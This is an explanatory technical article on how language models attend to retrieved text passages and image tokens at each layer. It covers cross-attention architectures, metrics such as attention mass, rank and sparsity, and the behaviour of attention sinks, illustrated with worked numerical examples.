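# How language models attend to retrieved passages and images, layer by layer

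## How a decoder takes in retrieved passages and images

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever fetches a few relevant passages or images from a collection, and a language model uses them as part of its input to answer a question. The collection might be Wikipedia, a company's internal files or an archive of photographs. *Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a retriever is needed because feeding the whole collection to the model would take too much computation, and because even models built for very long inputs remain unreliable when the relevant lines are few and scattered.

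Training stores many facts in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge and contrast them with contextual knowledge, which the model takes from the material supplied with the question. If a model receives a passage on the 1900 Summer Olympics and correctly names Paris as the host city, it may have used the passage, but it might also have been able to answer without it. A citation to the passage does not show that the model used it. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) note in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* that retrieval-augmented models cannot guarantee a faithful attribution of their answers to the passages.

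Researchers can test whether an answer comes from a retrieved passage or from training by giving the model a passage that contradicts what it learned. Kahardipraja and colleagues did this and compared the results with closed-book runs, in which the models had only the question. In their example, a passage describes Mike Tyson as a New York firefighter, so the answer "firefighter" suggests the model used the passage, and "boxer" suggests it relied on training. Ordinary retrieval doesn't allow this test, because a good passage often repeats what the model already learned. To find the source of an ordinary answer, researchers have to examine the layer-by-layer computation that produced it.

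### One question and three passages

Suppose the retriever returns three passages for the Olympic question: one on Athens in 1896, one on Paris in 1900 and one on St. Louis in 1904. Most commonly, a program pastes the passages and the question into one text, the prompt. A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each passage takes 100 tokens and the question takes 20, the model receives a sequence of 320 tokens.

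The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in many mid-sized models), and passes the vectors through a stack of decoder layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Researchers record it because information from the Paris passage must pass through it to reach the position where the model writes its answer.

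Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices fixed in training, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions visible from it, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it takes. For a head $h$, a position $i$ that receives information and a position $j$ that supplies it:

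$$A^h_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, while $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value vectors at position $j$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query and key match. The length of a query or key is $d_h$, which is 128 when a model divides 4,096 numbers among 32 heads. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from growing with that length. The fraction on the left is the softmax, which makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the weights $A^h_{ij}$ from one position sum to 1. The head's output, $z^h_i$, is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Many papers write this compactly as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})V$, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices. Kahardipraja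 and colleagues write it out head by head to isolate what each head contributes.

The softmax can sharply favour one token. If the last token of the prompt, from which the model will produce the first word of its answer, could attend to only three tokens, their scores might be 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Athens" and 1 for "Louis". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the attention weights are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. "Paris" scores two points higher than "Athens" and gets more than seven times the weight. In the real prompt, the head spreads its weight over all 320 tokens, and the attention mass on the Paris passage is the sum of 100 separate weights. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because the token's value vector may be small, and many heads put much of their weight on the first token regardless of its meaning (an attention sink).

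The condition $j \le i$ in the formula lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When the passages come before the question, the vectors at the passage positions do not depend on the question. The St. Louis passage can draw on the Paris passage that precedes it, but not vice versa.

When the heads have finished, the layer multiplies each head's output by a further matrix $W^h_O$, which restores the full width of 4,096, and adds the results to the vector that was already there. The feed-forward network then makes an addition of its own:

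$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h W^h_O\, z^h_i, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i')$$

The formulas omit normalisation, which rescales the vectors at each step. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, describes the layers of Meta's Llama models in the same two parts, each with its own addition. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next token.

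Because each layer adds its output to a shared sum, it is reasonable to study layers individually. A fact from the passage and a fact from training both reach the answer as terms in this sum, and an experimenter can measure one layer's term, or remove it and see how the output changes. The layers also run in a fixed order, so an experimenter can investigate at what depth the evidence arrives.

The same additions also make attention harder to interpret. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "Paris" holds much more than the word itself. Kahardipraja and colleagues cite this growing mixture, along with redundancy among heads, as a reason it is hard to see which heads contribute. Information can also take an indirect route. Information from "Paris" in the passage might move to the token "1900" in the question at an early layer, then from "1900" to the last token at a later one. The last token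 would then attend little to the passage, even though the answer came from there.

### Evidence in the token sequence

Most current systems handle retrieved text as in the Olympic example, and many handle images in nearly the same way. A vision encoder, a separate transformer, divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each. A projection then maps these vectors to the decoder's width, and they enter the sequence as text tokens do. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this arrangement for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of image-reading models from Alibaba. LLaVA, an open family of models used in much of the research on attention to images, works on the same principle.

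Here cross-modal attention from text tokens to image tokens is the part of ordinary self-attention in which the query comes from a text position and the key from an image position. Measuring it requires knowing which positions belong to the image. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) finds them in LLaVA from the position of a placeholder in the text and the length of the sequence after the image replaces that placeholder, and in Qwen-VL from markers at the start and end of the image.

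Every layer in such a model can draw on the evidence and also changes how it is represented, because the image positions have residual streams too. The drawback is that an image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens, and computation grows with the square of the sequence length, as Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*.

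### Evidence in separate cross-attention layers

Alternatively, an encoder processes the passages or images, and dedicated cross-attention layers in the decoder attend to its output. This keeps the evidence out of the decoder's sequence. The attention formula is the same, but the queries come from the text, while the keys and values come only from the encoded evidence.

Two early systems used cross-attention to give a decoder access to retrieved text. Fusion-in-Decoder, which Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave presented in 2020, encodes each passage with the question, separately from the other passages, and lets the decoder attend to all the encoded passages at once. Unlike in a prompt, the encoding of one passage can't include information from another. DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, encodes retrieved chunks of text and lets some of the decoder's layers attend to them through added cross-attention.

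Hoffer and colleagues have taken the idea further with INTRA, a system built on the encoder-decoder model T5Gemma2. It encodes 759,000 chunks of text once and reuses the encodings for every question. It makes its final selection without a separate retriever, ranking the chunks by how well they match the queries from the decoder's own cross-attention. With the same model writing the answers, this selection led to exactly correct answers on 48.8% of questions in HotPotQA, which requires facts from several passages, compared with 43.4% for the best competing method. On Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, a conventional retriever with a second ranking step did slightly better (55.1% against 53.7%). Removing a chunk hurt the answers more when INTRA had ranked it higher, which suggests that the queries carry information about what the decoder needs. However, Hoffer and colleagues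 trained about 164,000 additional parameters to produce the ranking, so it is not a plain record of attention.

Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision is the best-known recent example for images. Its model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, describes a text-only Llama 3.1 model with added cross-attention layers that feed the output of an image encoder into the language model. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Meta kept the language model's weights frozen while training the image encoder and the new layers.

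In the configuration file for a fine-tuned copy of the 11B model, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the decoder has 40 layers. Layers 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38 are cross-attention layers, and the other 32 are self-attention layers. The file does not state whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, but it is almost certainly 0. The file lists the encoder layers whose output the model uses as 3, 7, 15, 23 and 30, and *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* calls the same layers the 4th, 8th, 16th, 24th and 31st. Counting from 0 puts the first cross-attention layer at 10% of the model's depth and the last at 98%. A configuration for the 90B version, also on Hugging Face, continues the pattern up to layer 98, with 20 cross-attention layers out of 100.

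Other descriptions of the same model number its layers differently. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), places cross-attention after every fourth self-attention layer. The file has the same spacing, but only three self-attention layers come before the first cross-attention layer. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._model_builders* counts 32 layers for the 11B model and treats each cross-attention layer as an attachment to one of them.

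The cross-attention design is still in use. The OpenMOSS team's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a video model with 48 decoder layers. Twelve are cross-attention layers, and the other 36 never receive image tokens. The team chose this design so that new video frames can arrive while the model is generating text. The design also lets the model start its answer 2.8 times sooner than Qwen3-VL-8B, which was built from the same language model, and this advantage grows to 5.1 times as visual input increases.

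### What "attention to the evidence at layer 14" means

"Layer 14" means different things in these models. Layers are numbered from 0 below, so layer 14 is the fifteenth. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B come from *ViCA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation such models need.

| Model | Decoder layers | Layers that can attend to the image | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | all | text and image together, 47% of depth |
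| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | all | text and image together, 54% of depth |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 40 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38 | text only, 38% of depth |
| MOSS-VL | 48 | every fourth, from 2 to 46 | image only, 31% of depth |

In LLaVA, each token divides its attention among the image, the question, the instructions and the words already written. If the attention mass on the image at layer 14 is 0.2, the other 0.8 is on the text, and the split can change with the question. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the mass on the image at layer 14 is zero whatever the question, because that layer has no image tokens to attend to. At layer 13, the mass is 1 for every text token that has access to the image, even if the image is irrelevant. These layer numbers start from 0. If they started from 1, the layer with a mass of 1 would be layer 14.

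An attention mass that is always 0 or 1 doesn't show how much the model relies on the image. The distribution within the image still shows which patches receive the weight. With several images, the division of mass among those a text token may attend to is also informative. Hugging Face's *Mllama*, the documentation for Llama-3.2-Vision, describes software that cuts each image into up to four tiles and a mask that sets which tiles each text token may attend to.

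How strongly a cross-attention layer acts on the text depends on other quantities. One is the size of the value vectors. Another is a gate, a trained number $g$ that scales everything the heads add:

$$x_i' = x_i + \tanh(g) \sum_h W^h_O\, z^h_i$$

PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._component_builders* includes such gates for Llama-3.2-Vision on both the attention step and the feed-forward network that follows it. In MOSS-VL, the gates start at zero, so the new layers add nothing at first and training begins with the language model intact. After training, a gate has the same value for every input, so it can indicate how much a layer adds in general but not whether the model used the image for a particular question.

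The designs also differ in whether the image features change from layer to layer. In LLaVA, the image vectors pass through the decoder's own layers, so by layer 14 they may have absorbed information from any text that came before them. In Llama-3.2-Vision, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoder output and applies its own matrices to it. Some designs fall in between. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) connects early encoder layers to early decoder layers and deep ones to deep ones, so the decoder receives different image features at different depths.

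Text tokens in Llama-3.2-Vision still carry image information at layer 14, even though their attention to the image there is zero. Layers 3, 8 and 13 have already added some to their residual streams, and self-attention at layer 14 can pass it from one word to another. Comparing sources is harder when retrieval returns both text and pictures, because the model then uses both designs at once. Its 32 self-attention layers process the three Olympic passages, while a photograph of the Paris stadium enters through the other eight layers. The attention masses on a passage and on the photograph come from different layers and separate softmaxes, so comparing the two numbers cannot show which source mattered more.

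## Measuring attention to evidence at each layer

For the 320-token Olympic prompt, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer computes 1,024 attention matrices, each with 320 rows and 320 columns. They contain about 105 million weights, almost half of them zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. A graph of attention to the Paris passage has 32 points, one per layer. To draw it, a researcher has to choose which token's attention to measure, combine the weights on the passage's tokens into one score, and combine the heads. Papers differ in these choices, which can change which passage or layer scores highest.

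### Access to the matrices

These measurements require an open-weight model and software that returns its attention matrices. Commercial services generally return only the text. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) extracted the matrices with Hugging Face's Transformers library. At the time, vLLM, a faster program for running models, had no interface for extracting them.

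Storing every matrix also takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, the 320-token prompt needs about 210 megabytes, but a 10,000-token prompt needs about 205 gigabytes. A researcher who reads attention from a single token can keep one row per head instead, which takes about 20 megabytes for the longer prompt.

If the model that wrote the answer is closed, attention can be measured in an open model instead. To find the text in a long prompt that led to a malicious answer, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AttnTrace* giving the prompt and the answer to a model such as Llama-3.1-8B and reading its attention. This method is much less useful for comparing attention across layers, because the open model's layers may differ from the closed model's in number or function.

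Some layers can't attend to a distant passage. Google's Gemma-3 mixes global layers, which attend to the whole prompt, with local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens. When a local layer gives a distant passage no attention, this reflects the model's design, as with the text-only layers of Llama-3.2-Vision. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) count only Gemma-3's global layers.

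### Choosing a token, scoring a passage and combining heads

In a much shorter example prompt, the Paris passage has three tokens and the St. Louis passage has six, and the layer has two heads. From the last prompt token, head 1 gives the Paris tokens weights of 0.24, 0.03 and 0.03, and each St. Louis token 0.06. Head 2 gives each Paris token 0.02, one St. Louis token 0.40, and the other five 0.02 each. The remaining weight in both heads falls outside the two passages. From the question token "1900", the two heads average 0.45 on the Paris passage and 0.12 on the St. Louis passage.

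| Reading token | Heads | Passage score | Paris | St. Louis | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Head 1 | Sum | 0.30 | 0.36 | St. Louis |
| Last prompt token | Head 1 | Mean per token | 0.10 | 0.06 | Paris |
| Last prompt token | Head 1 | Largest weight | 0.24 | 0.06 | Paris |
| Last prompt token | Average of both | Mean per token | 0.060 | 0.072 | St. Louis |
| "1900" | Average of both | Mean per token | 0.15 | 0.02 | Paris |

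The last prompt token is a natural choice of reading token, because the model starts its answer from there. *The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) uses it for this reason. However, measuring attention only from this token misses indirect routes, such as the one through "1900".

Chen and colleagues average attention over all the question tokens, which catches some of these indirect routes. They used the resulting scores to reorder search results with Llama-3.1-8B. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, this method scored 76.1 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten. Using the last token alone scored 68.2. On MuSiQue, where a question needs several passages, the share of needed passages in the top five was 55.9% with averaging and 41.9% with the last token alone. These tests show that averaging over the question tokens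 is better for finding relevant passages, but not which token best shows where an answer came from, since a model can attend to a relevant passage and still answer from what it learned in training.

Other researchers measure attention from the answer's tokens. Wang and colleagues append the finished answer to the prompt and average the attention from all of its tokens. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) measures attention "while the model generates its first answer token". The query at that step comes from the last prompt token, one position before Wang and colleagues' average begins. The first answer token's own query helps to produce the second answer token.

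Averaging attention over a long answer can hide the few tokens that attend strongly to a passage. If ten tokens of a 100-token answer each give a passage 0.40 of their attention and the other 90 give it 0.02, the average is only 0.058. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "retriever" tokens, which cite the context, from "reasoner" tokens, which use what the model has already cited. It identifies the retriever tokens by evaluating the generated text with and without the context in the prompt.

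Chen and colleagues score a passage by adding up the attention weights on its tokens. They argue that this avoids a bias towards long passages because the weights from each reading token sum to 1. That argument is weak because a long passage can still take a larger share of the total. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a 200-token passage receives twice as much as a 100-token passage.

In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this length bias on more than 4,000 examples in which the correct passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. The correct passage outscored the longest irrelevant one in only 31% of cases when attention was summed over all heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but in 58% when only eight selected heads were used. Much of the bias therefore came from heads that contribute little to finding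 the right passage.

Liu and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens. This removes the advantage of length, but can penalise a long passage that contains one decisive sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore average only the $K$ tokens with the most attention. These are often periods and other delimiters, which Wang and colleagues keep because the model may use them to gather information from the sentence. Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, use only the largest weight.

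Misleading tokens can distort scores that are based on only a few tokens. *ReAttn* (2026) reports that passage tokens that repeat words from the question draw disproportionate attention. For instance, all three Olympic passages may contain "Olympics", so the word doesn't help identify the right one. *ReAttn* gives less weight to question words that appear in many of the passages.

**Combining heads.** Liu and colleagues average attention across all the heads in a layer. Suppose one of 32 heads puts 0.80 of its attention on the correct passage and the others each put 0.01 there. The layer's average is 0.035. A layer in which every head puts 0.05 on the passage would score higher, although none of its heads focuses on it. Scoring each layer by its strongest head would reverse the order, giving the first layer 0.80 and the second 0.05.

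When the score uses a maximum, it also matters whether the heads are averaged before or after the maximum is taken. Fu and colleagues average first. If two heads give 0.30 to different tokens of the Paris passage and 0.20 to the same token of the St. Louis passage, averaging first gives scores of 0.15 for Paris and 0.20 for St. Louis. Taking each head's maximum first gives 0.30 and 0.20. Averaging first therefore favours passages where the heads attend to the same token.

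Chen et al. and Wang et al. also combine scores from every layer. This is convenient for ranking passages but removes all information about depth. To make a layer-by-layer graph, a researcher applies the same formulas to each layer separately.

### Subtracting a baseline

A passage can also receive attention because of its position or punctuation. Chen and colleagues estimate this attention by running the model again with "N/A" in place of the question, then subtract the resulting weights from the original ones. The passages come before the question, so the second run can reuse their keys and values and adds only about 30% to the running time. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the subtraction lowered the SciFact score from 76.1 to 71.3.

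Karypis and colleagues measured how much of the effect of passage order the subtraction removes. They scored the same passages in five orders and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciFact, subtraction raised $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.43, so passage order still had a large effect.

The baseline fails if it contains information about what is relevant. Karypis and colleagues showed this with InstructIR, a set of questions that come with long descriptions of the person asking. When they replaced the question with "N/A" but kept the description, the model still attended to passages that suited that person. Subtracting this baseline removed the signal they wanted, and the nDCG@10 of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.7 to 22.8. When they also removed the description from the baseline, the score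 rose to 81.0.

After subtraction, a score is no longer a share of attention and can be negative. A score of zero means the question did not change how much attention the passage received, though the passage may still have received a lot.

### Attention mass and passage rank

Attention mass is the simplest measure for a layer. For evidence $E$, such as a passage or an image, and a set of reading tokens $R$, the mass at layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads is:

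$$M^\ell(E) = \frac{1}{H\,|R|} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in E} A^{\ell,h}_{ij}$$

If the reading token is the last prompt token, $|R|$ is 1. A mass of 0.2 means the average head gives a fifth of its attention to the evidence.

Attention mass is a sum, so it grows with the number of tokens. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that image tokens made up 64% of the input on average in tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a head that spread its attention evenly across all tokens would give the image 64% of it. The paper reports both the total for each group of tokens and the total divided by the group's size. These two measures can rank groups differently. An image of 576 tokens with a mass of 0.20 receives more attention than a 20-token question with a mass of 0.10, but the average question token receives about 14 times as much as the average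 image token.

Liu and colleagues compare the attention per token in the evidence with the average for the whole context:

$$\text{relative attention} = \frac{M^\ell(E)/|E|}{M^\ell(C)/|C|}$$

Here $C$ is the context, meaning all the retrieved text, and $|E|$ and $|C|$ are token counts. If the three 100-token Olympic passages receive a total attention mass of 0.30, 0.20 of which goes to the Paris passage, the relative attention to Paris is 2, or 200%. It is also 200% if an attention sink leaves only 0.03 for all the passages and Paris gets 0.02. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing passages within a layer, but it doesn't show how much attention the evidence receives overall. Its maximum also depends on the prompt. It is 300% for a passage that makes up a third of the context and 2,000% for one that makes up a twentieth.

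A researcher who knows which passage is correct can instead calculate its rank. Fu and colleagues score each passage $p$ as follows:

$$s^\ell(p) = \max_{i \in Q,\; j \in p} \; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell,h}_{ij}, \qquad \text{rank}^\ell(p^*) = 1 + \#\{p : s^\ell(p) > s^\ell(p^*)\}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of question tokens, $p^*$ is the correct passage, and the second formula counts the passages that score higher. Averaging the ranks over many questions gives one number per layer. Random ordering would give an average rank of 10.5 among 20 passages, or 2 among 3. For questions that require several steps, Fu and colleagues calculate a separate rank for the passage needed at each step, so they can compare the depths at which the model attends to each one.

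The layer that gives the correct passage the most mass may not rank it first. Suppose layer 10 gives the correct passage, Paris, a mass of 0.30 and the St. Louis passage 0.36, while layer 20 gives them 0.20 and 0.04. Layer 10 attends more to the Paris passage, but only layer 20 ranks it first by mass. Rank also ignores the size of the lead, so a passage ahead by 0.201 to 0.200 gets the same rank as one ahead by 0.90 to 0.01.

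### Attention with and without the answer

Retrieved passages usually contain much more than the answer. In *LFD*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) measure how much the answer span, the words that support the answer, affects a layer's attention. They record each head's attention distribution from the last prompt token, then set the span's scores to minus infinity before the softmax. This reduces the span's weights to zero and redistributes its attention among the other tokens. In the Olympic example, the span might be "Paris" or the clause that names it as the host.

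They compare the original distribution $\alpha$ with the altered one $\hat\alpha$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and average the result over the heads:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha \,\|\, \hat\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \alpha_j \ln \frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \hat\alpha_j \ln \frac{\hat\alpha_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\alpha_j + \hat\alpha_j}{2}$$

Terms with a weight of zero count as zero. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, if they have no token in common.

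This looks like a richer measure than attention mass, but for a single head it contains the same information. Masking the scores leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions, so the result depends only on the mass $a$ that the head originally gave to the span:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a \ln 2 + (1-a)\ln(1-a) - (2-a)\ln\left(1 - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)\right]$$

A mass of 0.1 gives 0.036, a mass of 0.5 gives 0.216 and a mass of 1 gives 0.693. These values don't depend on how the attention is distributed within the span or among the other tokens.

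For the same average mass, a layer's average divergence is slightly higher when a few heads do most of the attending, because the curve of divergence against mass bends upwards. If one of ten heads gives the span half its attention and the others give it none, the average divergence is 0.022. If all ten give it 0.05, the average mass is the same but the average divergence is 0.018.

Sun and colleagues also delete the span from the prompt and run the model again. They then compare each layer's feed-forward output at the last token between the two runs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Unlike the masked comparison, this test includes the indirect effects of the missing words on everything the model computes afterwards.

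### How concentrated the attention is

A layer may give an image a large mass but spread it over hundreds of patches. To measure sparsity in the sense of concentration on few tokens, researchers often use entropy. They first divide each weight on the image by the image's total mass, so that the results $p_1, \dots, p_N$ sum to 1 over its $N$ patches. Then they calculate:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \ln p_j, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln N}$$

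Here $H$ is the entropy, not the number of heads. Its maximum is $\ln N$, when all patches receive equal attention, and $H/\ln N$ is the normalized entropy. The sparsity index $S$ runs from 0 for perfectly even attention to 1 when a single patch receives all of it. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) uses this index to compare layers, measuring attention from key text tokens such as names and numbers. Jung and Wang use the same formula at the last prompt token and call the result sharpness.

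If four patches have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes $-0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx 0.250$ to the entropy and the others about 0.230 each, for a total of 0.940. Dividing by $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ gives a normalized entropy of 0.68, so $S$ is about 0.32.

If attention falls evenly on $k$ of $N$ patches, the formula simplifies to $S = 1 - \ln k / \ln N$. Attention on four patches gives a score of 0.50 if the image has 16 patches, but about 0.78 if it has 576, the number of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Scores also differ when attention covers the same fraction of the image. Four patches out of 16 and 144 out of 576 are both a quarter, but the second gives only 0.22. Scores are therefore not comparable between images with different numbers of patches, which is a serious problem for models such as Qwen2-VL that use more tokens for larger images.

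Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, offer an alternative. They tested fifteen measures against six criteria, one of which is that duplicating every value should leave the sparsity unchanged. Only the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, met all six. With the values sorted from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(N)}$, it is:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)} \, \frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

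| Distribution of attention within the image | Sparsity index $S$ | Gini index $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 on four patches | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Even over 4 of 16 patches | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Even over 16 of 64 patches | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Even over 144 of 576 patches | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Even over 4 of 576 patches | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Half on one of 16 patches, the rest even | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Cutting each of 16 patches into four equal parts lowers $S$ from 0.50 to 0.33, even though the attention covers the same area. The Gini index stays at 0.75, so it is better for measuring what fraction of an image receives attention. To measure the number of patches instead, a researcher can use $e^H$, which is 4 when attention is spread evenly over four patches, whatever the size of the image.

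None of these measures shows how much attention the image receives. Raw weights of 0.014, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.002 give the image 2% of all attention, while 0.28, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04 give it 40%. Both sets become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when divided by their totals, so $S$ is 0.32 in either case. If a paper reports sparsity without mass, a layer that gives the image almost no attention can look highly focused on it. Jung and Wang report the two separately.

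Heatmaps can also make weak attention look strong. *Who is in the Spotlight* rescales the attention weights in a chosen region so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The most attended patch therefore appears in full red even if its original weight was tiny.

As with the passage scores, averaging the heads before calculating $S$ can change the result. Suppose an image has four patches and two heads each put all their attention on a different patch. Each head has an $S$ of 1, but averaging their weights gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which has an $S$ of 0.50. Jung and Wang calculate $S$ for each head, which distinguishes one head that attends to two patches from two heads that attend to one each.

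A high index also doesn't mean the model found the right part of the image. The last row of the table could describe a head that gives half its attention either to the patch with the answer or to a blank background patch that acts as an attention sink. In the second case, if a researcher removes the sink and recalculates, the other 15 patches share the attention equally, and $S$ drops from 0.26 to 0.

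## Why a large attention weight can have little effect

Suppose an attention head gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token of the Olympic prompt and 0.2 to the Paris passage. Value vectors can differ greatly in size, so the token with the larger weight may have the smaller effect. If each value vector were a single number, −0.1 for the first token and 2 for the passage, the output would be 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.32. The passage adds 0.40 to the output and the first token subtracts only 0.08, even though the first token has four times the weight.

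Real models often show a similar mismatch. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of a text received 70.8% of the attention on average but contributed only 14.2% of the attention layers' output.

### Attention sinks

The first token in these examples is an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads in Llama and other widely used models. Delimiters, words with little meaning and background patches in images can also become sinks.

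Su and colleagues describe one test that labels a token a sink if the total attention it receives is more than 1,000 times the average. This threshold can only work for long texts. The weights from each position sum to 1, so the average total is 1, and no token in a 320-token prompt can receive more than 320.

The softmax tends to produce sinks because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. If all 320 tokens have the same score, the head adds the average of 320 unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token's score is seven points higher than the rest, that token takes about 77% of the weight. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds less than a quarter as much as it would with equal scores.

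*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token usually takes this role. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while each later token receives an average of several value vectors. Averages vary less than single values (the mean of ten independent values has about a third of the standard deviation of one), so the first token's vector stands out.

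In Llama-2-7B, a few feed-forward neurons in layer 1 respond strongly to this unusual vector and add very large values to a few of its 4,096 dimensions. Around layer 2, about 6% of the way through the model, these values begin to dominate the match between queries and the first token's key, and attention to that token rises sharply.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink too. Increasing the variance of its attention output also made it a sink, but just lengthening the vector did not. When they pretrained a model with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1, its sinks were much weaker.

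These results are relevant to systems that process each retrieved passage separately so they can reuse its keys and values. The first token of every passage then attends only to itself, so each passage may begin with its own attention sink.

### Whether sinks are idle

Many researchers regard sinks as a way for a head to do nothing. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) traces them to a fixed vector at the sink's position. The query and key matrices make this vector a strong match for every query, while the value matrix maps it to nearly zero. Nearly inactive heads may be useful because they keep deep models from mixing the tokens of a long text too quickly, according to an argument by Federico Barbero and colleagues summarised in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026).

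Some simple mathematics supports this view. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a sink must have a small value vector if the head's output is to be small. If the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and the longest value vector has length $V_{\max}$, then:

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

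For example, if a sink receives 95% of the attention and the output is zero, the sink's value vector can be at most 5.3% as long as the longest value vector.

Small value vectors can still matter. Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 6% to 94% of its depth. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, rose steadily as the vector got shorter. If this attention sink added almost nothing to the output, shrinking its value vector should have made little difference.

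Cunningham and Cirone attribute this to the direction of the first token's value vector. It has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the value vectors of later tokens, which average about 0.2 with one another. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their effects add up because their value vectors point in similar directions. Attention to the first token, the sink, cancels part of this total because its value vector points partly the other way.

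The same thing happens in the opening example, where the output is zero when the first token's weight is about 0.952 but −0.1 when the weight is 1. The head therefore adds least when it still gives some attention to the passage. The rise in perplexity is good evidence that the sink's value matters, but weaker evidence that cancellation is the reason.

The two views may describe different sinks. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that some sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Other sinks, in deeper layers, had value vectors of the usual length and added nearly the same information to every patch.

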